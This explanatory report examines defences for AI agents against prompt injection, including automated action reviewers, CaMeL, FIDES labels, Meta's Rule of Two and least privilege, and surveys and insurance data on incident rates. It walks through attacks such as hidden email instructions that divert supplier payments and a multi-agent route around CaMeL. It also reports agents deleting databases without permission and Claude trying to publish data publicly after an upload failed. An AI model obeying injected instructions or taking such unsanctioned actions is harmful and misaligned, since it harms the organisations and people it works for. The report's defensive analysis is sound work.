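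Anthropic has also addressed the reviewer's tendency to infer consent that the user hasn't given. Sending code or secrets outside the organisation is now in a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. To do this, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a model still decides whether an action belongs in the category, so a misclassified action could still be approved.

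### OpenAI's reviewer reads more

Codex works inside a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the automated reviewer examines only requests to go beyond these limits.

Auto-review reads tool results as well as the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, and it can look up missing facts itself. If it monitored the accounts agent, it could check whether an account number came from the supplier's email. The drawback is that it would also read any hostile text in that email.

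*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

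Handling refusals this way makes false alarms less of a problem. The firm's detector would wrongly block about 400 harmless calls a day, but if the agents recovered from just over half of these by themselves, as agents at OpenAI do, fewer than 200 would need a person's attention.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injected ones. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. For a payments agent, however, tampering with data includes changing a supplier's bank account details.

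Auto-review did worse in an outside comparison by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic paid for, stopping only about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI's testers also found cases where Auto-review wrongly approved commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox and other set limits |
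| Reads the user's messages and tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Reads tool results | No, though a separate probe scans them | Yes |
| Stops after repeated refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| Developer's own miss rate on stolen data | 5.7% | Under 1%, in a set that also includes running outside code |

The last row can't settle which reviewer is better, since each company wrote its own test.

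The research system *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to finding out what prompted an agent's proposed action. It removes instructions from the outside text and has the model choose its next step again, in repeat runs that have no real effect. If the proposed action depends on the removed instructions, AgentSentry revises it and lets the agent continue with the cleaned text.

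No attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo, the older benchmark of fixed attacks. Its false-positive rate was 2.06% to 5.15%, equivalent to two to five of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks. The accounts agent would be a hard case for it, because the supplier's genuine request for new payment terms is also an instruction in an email.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a good reviewer may eventually let an attempt through. If the reviewer misses 5.7% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of a dozen will get through about half the time. If the agent doesn't have permission to take an action, it can't take that action no matter how many times an attacker tries.

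### Taking away access

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to decide whether to allow it. For the accounts agent as first described, this would be sending out a year of invoices or changing a supplier's payment details. Each limit below removes a particular harm.

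| Limit on the accounts agent | Harm it removes | What an injected instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No access to old invoices | Theft of last year's invoices | Read current supplier records |
| No permission to change bank details | Payments diverted through a changed record | Change payment terms |
| Credentials that expire with the task | Use of a stolen key a week later | Misuse the access during the task |
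| A sandbox with no general network access | Data sent out by web request, or new software downloaded | Misuse the tools that remain |
| Email only to addresses already on file | Invoices sent to a stranger | Send data to a supplier whose mailbox criminals control |
| A ceiling enforced by the payment system | One large theft | Make several smaller payments, unless a daily total also applies |

The first two rows are examples of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The agent can update payment terms without old invoices or bank details, so removing its access to both doesn't affect this job. It is difficult to keep access that narrow once somebody gives the agent a second job.

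Short-lived credentials help by limiting how long a stolen key works. In OpenAI's design, each task gets its own token, which records who asked for the work and what it covers. The software exchanges this token for temporary access to one system at a time and keeps the credentials out of the context window. At Cline, somebody used a stolen publishing key 20 days after the hostile issue appeared, by which time a key that lasted an hour would have expired.

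Expiry is also useful because staff have to both stop an agent's task and cancel its credentials to shut it down. OpenAI points out that stopping the task may leave the credentials valid elsewhere, and that cancelling them doesn't stop work already under way.

The guide's invoice agent example shows a gap in simple limits on vendor and amount. The agent tries to renew an expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can keep processing invoices. The company has approved the vendor, and the amount is below the ceiling, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A payment system that accepted only payments matched to an approved invoice would refuse this one, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

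OpenAI wants companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment system should enforce the payment limit, because the model may not follow a limit written in the agent's prompt. A reviewing model can flag doubtful cases, but OpenAI says it should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

### When the allowed destination is the problem

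Limits on outbound traffic are only as good as the list of permitted destinations. ForcedLeak worked because a domain on Salesforce's trusted list had expired. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* uses the case to criticise companies that concentrate on filtering input, arguing that "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". The case also shows a weakness in controlling actions, because the security software registered only ordinary traffic to an approved address.

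Even a legitimate destination can be unsafe. Guan's attacks on coding agents leaked credentials through GitHub, which those agents had to use. The accounts agent likewise has to email suppliers, so a list of permitted addresses needs a second rule about which data can go to each one.

Sandboxes need regular attention too. Anthropic describes its own as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's snapshot suggests the effort can be worthwhile, since the sandbox handled about 93% of actions without review by a model or a person.

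### Writing the plan before reading the mail

Some designs keep outside text from influencing which actions the agent takes. The best known, CaMeL, was published in 2025 and develops Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads the outside text.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain how CaMeL works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from outside. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a security policy before every tool call.

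To process the morning's supplier mail, the program might fetch the messages, use the reading model to extract each supplier's new payment terms, update the records and send confirmations. The hidden paragraph reaches only the reading model. It can't make the program open last year's invoices, because the program has no step that does this and nothing in the email can add one.

The hidden text can still corrupt a value, for example by making the reading model return 90 days instead of 45, and the program would then record the wrong terms. It could also affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program included a step for changing bank details, an attacker might supply the account number. The security policy has to cover these cases, for example by refusing any bank account number that came from an email.

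The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent fetched text from a database, and another included it in an instruction to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as coming from its user and sent private data to an outside address. Anthropic's auto mode has the same problem, because an instruction from one agent looks like a user's request to the agent that receives it. Its reviewer therefore checks the work both when an agent hands it over and when the results come back.

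The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. It stopped every attack in their tests.

### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for those two models.

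Most failures happened because the program had to be complete before the agent saw any data. A CaMeL agent can therefore follow only the paths that the planning model anticipated, whereas an ordinary agent can call another tool when it finds something unexpected.

The benefit was smallest for the models that were already hardest to attack. On a separate benchmark of injection attacks, CaMeL and multi-CaMeL reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% and zero, respectively. Most of the attacks that succeeded without either defense were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The undefended success rate was 1.5% against Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5.

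Going by those figures alone, a company using a strong model would lose a lot of completed work to prevent very few attacks. The argument for accepting that loss is that the benchmark used fixed attacks, and strong models do much worse when the attacker adapts. CaMeL relies on software that tracks the data rather than on the model recognising an attack, so clever wording in an email doesn't help the attacker. That software has known gaps, however. One of the paper's authors also helped design CaMeL, though the paper openly reports CaMeL's failures.

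Agents that operate a computer through the screen lose more performance. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to prepare for every window and pop-up that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance with this method on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Some smaller open models improved, apparently because the method made them plan more carefully.

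### Labels in Microsoft's tools

Microsoft has come closest to putting this kind of design into products. In May 2026 it added FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES gives each piece of content two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for how confidential it is. Anything the agent produces from several sources inherits the strictest labels among them.

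Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels with that tool's rules. For example, a rule could block a tool that changes bank details once the agent has read any untrusted text. Even if the agent then tried to follow malicious instructions in the supplier's email, it would be unable to make the change.

Confidentiality labels can also list who may read something. An answer based on two documents may then go only to people allowed to read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's mail. Priya has emailed Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has emailed to ask about sales. Only Alex may read an answer that draws on both emails, so the agent can't send it to Marco without review. The rule would catch an innocent mistake as well as an attack.

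Strict labels would soon interfere with the accounts agent's work, because after it opens one supplier's email, everything it does for the rest of the task counts as untrusted. The firm would have to let the tool for payment terms accept untrusted content, since the agent's job includes changing terms at a supplier's request. It could keep the strict rule for bank details. FIDES can also request human approval instead of refusing an action. Inattentive approvers would again be a problem, but they would receive fewer requests, each with a stated reason.

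Forgetting to label a data source can leave a gap, because Microsoft's software treats unlabeled content as trusted and public by default. The company has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. It has also added experimental support for the labels to GitHub's command-line coding agent, but that version doesn't yet cover every tool.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a company can apply before building anything. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it reads input an attacker could have written, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change something or communicate with the outside world. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover harmful changes.

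In Meta's example, a research assistant can browse any website and fill in forms, but its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. An attacker could take over the agent through a hostile page but would find little worth stealing. An internal coding agent can be allowed to access and change production systems if the company filters the agent's input by author.

The accounts agent has all three properties. The firm could remove the third by having the agent prepare drafts and changes that a person then sends or applies, much as Microsoft's Payables Agent does. If an agent must have all three, Meta requires supervision, either through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The most useful business agents therefore depend on an approval step that missed most dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm warnings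 and that the rule does not suit agents that run in the background well.

Meta reports no measurements of how much work the rule prevents or how many attacks it stops. The rule is most useful for finding agents that need a redesign.

### How much usefulness to give up

OWASP advises planning for a model that attackers will fool. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Limits on access and designs like CaMeL both fit this advice.

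One objection to strict limits is that they remove much of what makes an agent useful. Companies buy agents to handle requests that nobody anticipated, but CaMeL's main weakness is that a person or model has to anticipate them. An agent that can't act on the emails it receives, reach new services or contact new people may be little better than conventional software.

Limits that obstruct people's work can also make a company less safe. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switched off the Codex sandbox or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. When users do this, the company loses the protection and no longer knows accurately what its agents can do.

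The objection is much stronger for some agents, such as coding agents. Their next step is hard to predict, so fixed rules either block too much or allow too much. Anthropic and OpenAI use a model to judge the cases their rules don't settle, and accept that it will miss some harmful actions.

The accounts agent's job is narrow enough that the firm can permit its few routine actions, refuse almost everything else, and pass unusual requests to an employee. The firm gives up automatic changes to bank details, which adds about three hours of phone calls a day.

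## Do organisations that log and require approval have fewer incidents?

No published study appears to have compared incident rates in similar organisations with and without logging and approval requirements for their AI agents, so the answer is unknown. Such a study would need organisations with similar numbers of agents and similar levels of access, because a company whose agents only summarise documents will have few serious incidents whether or not it logs their actions. The organisations would also have to count incidents in the same way. The best study would assign the control at random, for example by requiring approval for a randomly chosen half of a company's agents.

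In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said no study had yet tested whether organisations with detailed technical frameworks have fewer incidents than those with only broad governance. That question is closely related to whether organisations that log and require approval have fewer incidents. Koyejo called the field "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison", according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*.

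Most of the figures in circulation come from surveys instead.

### What the surveys counted

The most quoted figure is that 88% of firms had an agent incident within a year. It comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, and it includes incidents that firms only suspected. Gravitee's examples, all of which can happen without an attacker, are agents that exposed confidential data, acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission.

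It isn't clear who was surveyed to produce the 88% figure. Gravitee's announcement describes a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, while VentureBeat's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats* (2026) attributes the figure to a survey of 919 executives and practitioners. According to Shadow AI Watch, these were two separate surveys. VentureBeat adds that only 21% could see what their agents were doing as they ran, so many of the 88% may have suspected incidents they couldn't confirm.

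The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security research, released two surveys five days apart in April. In *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. A security company paid for each survey and helped write its questions.

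Two later surveys also counted near-misses. The research firm EMA ran one for Cequence Security, reported in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). The other, VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* (June 2026), at least separates near-misses from confirmed incidents.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
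| Gravitee | 750 or 919 | Security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% | Gravitee, which sells agent management |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 | Agent-related incident | 65% | Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | 445 | Security incident involving an agent | 47% | Zenity, which sells agent monitoring and detection |
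| EMA, published August 2026 | 202 | Agent acted outside its intended scope | 65%, of which 36 points were near-misses | Cequence, which sells security for software interfaces |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | 107 | Confirmed incident or near-miss | 54%, of which 36 points were near-misses | VentureBeat |

The lowest figure in the table is VentureBeat's 18%, which counts only confirmed incidents. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 18% and 88%.

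None of these totals shows how many incidents involved prompt injection. Broad definitions can also include very minor events. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026*, 37% of 1,253 security professionals said an AI tool had caused an operational issue in the past year, but only 8% reported significant disruption. The other 29% described the issue as a minor nuisance.

VentureBeat's earlier survey, often quoted next to Gravitee's 88%, covered 108 enterprises in three waves from January to March 2026 and dealt mainly with spending and priorities. The share who ranked auditability as a top concern rose from 28% in February (14 of 50 respondents) to 65% in March (13 of 20). With only 20 respondents, the March figure has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and VentureBeat treats that wave as only a rough indication.

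### Firms with human review still have incidents

The survey funded by Token Security covered both human review and incidents. In 53% of organisations, agents did low-risk tasks alone and people reviewed the riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person in the loop for most tasks. So 77% of organisations had some form of human review. Since 65% had an incident, at least 42% must have had both (77 + 65 − 100).

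So review doesn't prevent all incidents, and we can't tell from these totals whether it prevents any. They are compatible with an incident rate of 55% among organisations with review and 100% among the rest, which would be a strong argument for review, but also with 84% among organisations with review and zero among the rest. A breakdown of incidents by type of oversight would be the place to start, but the Alliance's published summary doesn't include one.

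The same survey found that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had, in the past year, discovered agents they didn't know about. The Alliance presents this as a contradiction, and for some firms it surely is. But a firm that looks hard for unknown agents will find more of them and have better reason to be confident.

### Better logs find more incidents

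As with unknown agents, the number of incidents a firm reports is the true number multiplied by the share it notices, and observability is supposed to raise that share.

Reported incidents can stay level or rise even when controls work, because logging can help a firm notice more of the incidents it has. Suppose a firm has 40 incidents a year, notices a quarter of them and reports those ten. It then starts keeping full traces and requiring approval for risky actions. Incidents fall by half, to 20, but the firm now notices half of them, so it reports ten again. Its managers could reasonably conclude that the controls had achieved nothing. If the firm noticed three quarters, it would report 15, and the controls would seem to have made things worse.

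| | True incidents | Share noticed | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| After, with detection doubled | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| After, with detection tripled | 20 | 75% | 15 |

Differences in detection this large are plausible. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 32% of respondents had no visibility into agents' actions, and another 35% would learn of a risky action only from the logs afterwards. A firm with no visibility can truthfully answer that it knows of no incidents. EMA found that 46% of organisations couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days.

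In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58% of respondents said detection and response took five hours or longer. The Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) describes monitoring as largely periodic at 59% of organisations.

A firm could plant test injections to estimate its detection rate, then use that rate to correct its incident count. Ten reported incidents would imply 40 actual incidents at a 25% detection rate, or 20 at 50%. The surveys asked people how confident they were, which isn't a substitute for an estimated detection rate.

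Surveys that ask only whether a firm had an incident can also understate a control's effect, even if detection is perfect. If incidents occur at random and average four a year per firm, about 98% of firms will have at least one in a year. A control that halved the average to two would reduce that share to about 86%, a drop of only 12 percentage points, which a survey of a hundred firms could easily miss.

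### Firms buy controls after an incident

Firms can also add controls after an incident. In VentureBeat's June survey, 42.1% (24 of 57) of firms that had had an incident or near-miss planned to buy, add or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14.0% (7 of 50) of the others.

If all 31 firms buy new tools and no others do, 77% of the buyers will have had an incident or near-miss, compared with 43% of the rest. A survey taken the next day would find a correlation between new tools and incidents, even though the tools would not yet have had time to cause or prevent any.

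Cybersecurity Insiders found the same sequence in its survey, where 39% of respondents had had a near-miss with sensitive data that made them reconsider their security approach, and 22% had already made significant changes as a result. To avoid confusing cause with effect, researchers have to establish which controls a firm had before the period in which they count incidents.

Heavy users of agents also have more to protect and more chances for something to go wrong. VentureBeat found incidents or near-misses at 63% of enterprises with more than 1,000 employees and 49% of smaller ones. FusionAuth's *The 2026 State of AI and Identity Report* (2026) advertises that 88% of "extremely confident" organisations had already had a confirmed AI identity breach. This may be because they deploy more AI or are better at confirming a breach, since confidence itself is unlikely to cause breaches.

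Some biases make controls look more effective than they are. A careful company may keep good logs, limit its agents' access and train its staff, so the combined effect of all three may be wrongly attributed to the logs. A VentureBeat comparison has this problem. Of the 74 firms where agents shared credentials, 63.5% had an incident or near-miss, against 40.9% of the 22 firms where every agent had its own limited identity. This is consistent with the case for least privilege, but with so few firms, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from slightly below zero to about 46 percentage points. VentureBeat also acknowledges that the relationship may not be causal. It published no such comparison for firms that monitor their agents, although 47% said they did.

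Gravitee, Token Security, Zenity and Cequence also have a commercial interest in the results, because they sell remedies for the problems their surveys describe. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor who helps write the questions has a reason to prefer a broad definition of an incident.

### Harm in real coding sessions

The closest thing to field evidence on approval comes from Claude Code. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live business system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

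Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the experiment with planted commands, this data comes from real sessions with real consequences. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 and all 63 flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as the published figures. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each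 mode.

Users also had to opt in to auto mode, which was not yet the default. Someone working on a production database may prefer to approve each step, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm simply because more of them touched something important. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a company with strict data rules may not resemble them.

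The grading may also make auto mode look safer than it is, because auto mode's reviewer and the grader are both models that judge whether the user wanted an action. If they make the same mistakes, the grader will miss some of the harm that the reviewer let through. Having people grade a sample without knowing the mode would have tested for this.

The comparison's main limitation is that both groups had some form of review. Anthropic published no harm rate for sessions with all permission prompts turned off, so the comparison can't show how much harm manual approval prevents. It is modest evidence that the automated reviewer does better than people who click through prompts, which is consistent with the tester study. The grading also covered harm from any cause, so the result doesn't measure protection against prompt injection.

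Anthropic's examples of prevented harm are just as broad, and include a case where nobody had attacked the agent. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, which would have leaked data. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a refusal by auto mode. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer catches real problems, but a count of refusals includes false alarms.

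### What insurers have paid for

Insurance claims partly avoid the detection problem, because a company can notice a missing payment even if nobody reads the agent's logs. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from the cyber insurer Resilience draws on its own claims from January 2024 to June 2026, mainly from companies with average revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2026, Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection or the misuse of agents. Social engineering, which means deceiving a person, accounted for 85.3% of losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier.

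This is better evidence than the surveys provide that serious losses from prompt injection were still rare among such companies, but it is far from proof that there were none. Only 3.4% of claims in that half-year led to a loss, or about 1.6 per 100 policies, so the total was probably small. Data theft may go unnoticed, and an adjuster may record a diverted payment as ordinary transfer fraud. Some insurers are also adding AI exclusions, which could keep future losses out of the figures.

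Resilience recommends calling back on a known number and requiring two people to approve transactions. It describes a finance chief who wired money after an audio meeting in which AI-generated voices imitated the chief executive and a lawyer. The bank recovered all the money. Resilience argues that a call to the real chief executive would have stopped the transfer, which seems right, but its report doesn't compare losses between companies that make such calls and companies that don't. The report also doesn't record which of Resilience's customers log their agents' actions or require approval for them.

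### A study of companies that were all breached

IBM's annual study of breach costs, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), covers 602 organisations and records their controls. About one in five had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% had access controls on their AI models and data.

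Taken at face value, these figures imply that access controls have a very large effect. About 126 organisations had an AI-related breach, and only about ten of those had access controls. The breach rate would then be about 4% among the 241 organisations with access controls, compared with 32% among the 361 without.

| | Organisations | AI-related breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
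| Without | 361 | 116 | 32% |

The eightfold difference is probably much too large. People who have just had an AI breach are likely to say their controls weren't "proper", while people whose breach had nothing to do with AI have less reason to look closely at theirs. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that every governance figure in the study is self-reported, that the sample isn't statistical, and that the results show association, not cause.

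All 602 organisations in IBM's study had had a breach of some kind, so the study excludes any company whose controls prevented breaches entirely. IBM can compare costs among breached companies but can't establish how likely a company is to have a breach.

Access control is a different measure from logging or approval. The study does include "approval processes", which 38% of organisations had, but companies use these to decide whether to deploy an AI system, not to approve an agent's individual actions, such as a payment.

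IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection breach at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. This suggests that such breaches are expensive for companies like those in the sample, but the figures don't measure how often they happen.

### How insurers answered the question for ordinary attacks

A better design exists for conventional cyber security. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims data also included incidents that companies reported but that caused no insured loss. For each control, Marsh McLennan calculated

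signal strength = P(claim | control absent) / P(claim | control present).

A value above 1 means that companies with the control had fewer claims. Logging and monitoring scored 2.19, so companies without it were more than twice as likely to have a claim. A later Marsh analysis also ranked logging and monitoring in the top three of 12 controls, according to Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*.

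This is the most encouraging evidence for observability and deserves some weight, but the control involved more than logging. To answer yes, a company needed a security team or an outside provider with set alert thresholds and monitoring for unauthorised access. A hijacked agent uses an authorised account, so this kind of monitoring may miss it.

The same study shows that a simple ratio can mislead. Requiring a second login factor for administrators scored 0.85, meaning that companies that did so had more claims than those that didn't. Marsh McLennan reads this as no discernible effect, and few people would take it as a reason to drop the second factor. Companies that also required it for remote access and sensitive data had a combined score of 1.44. Each control's score doesn't account for what else a company does, so the 2.19 for logging may include the benefit of other good practices.

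An insurer could repeat the exercise for agents by asking at each renewal which actions require approval and whether the company keeps the text its agents read. If 1% of companies without a control had a loss involving an agent each year, and the control halved that rate, the insurer would need about 4,700 companies with the control and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The 1% assumption may be too high, since there were no such losses in Resilience's latest half-year.
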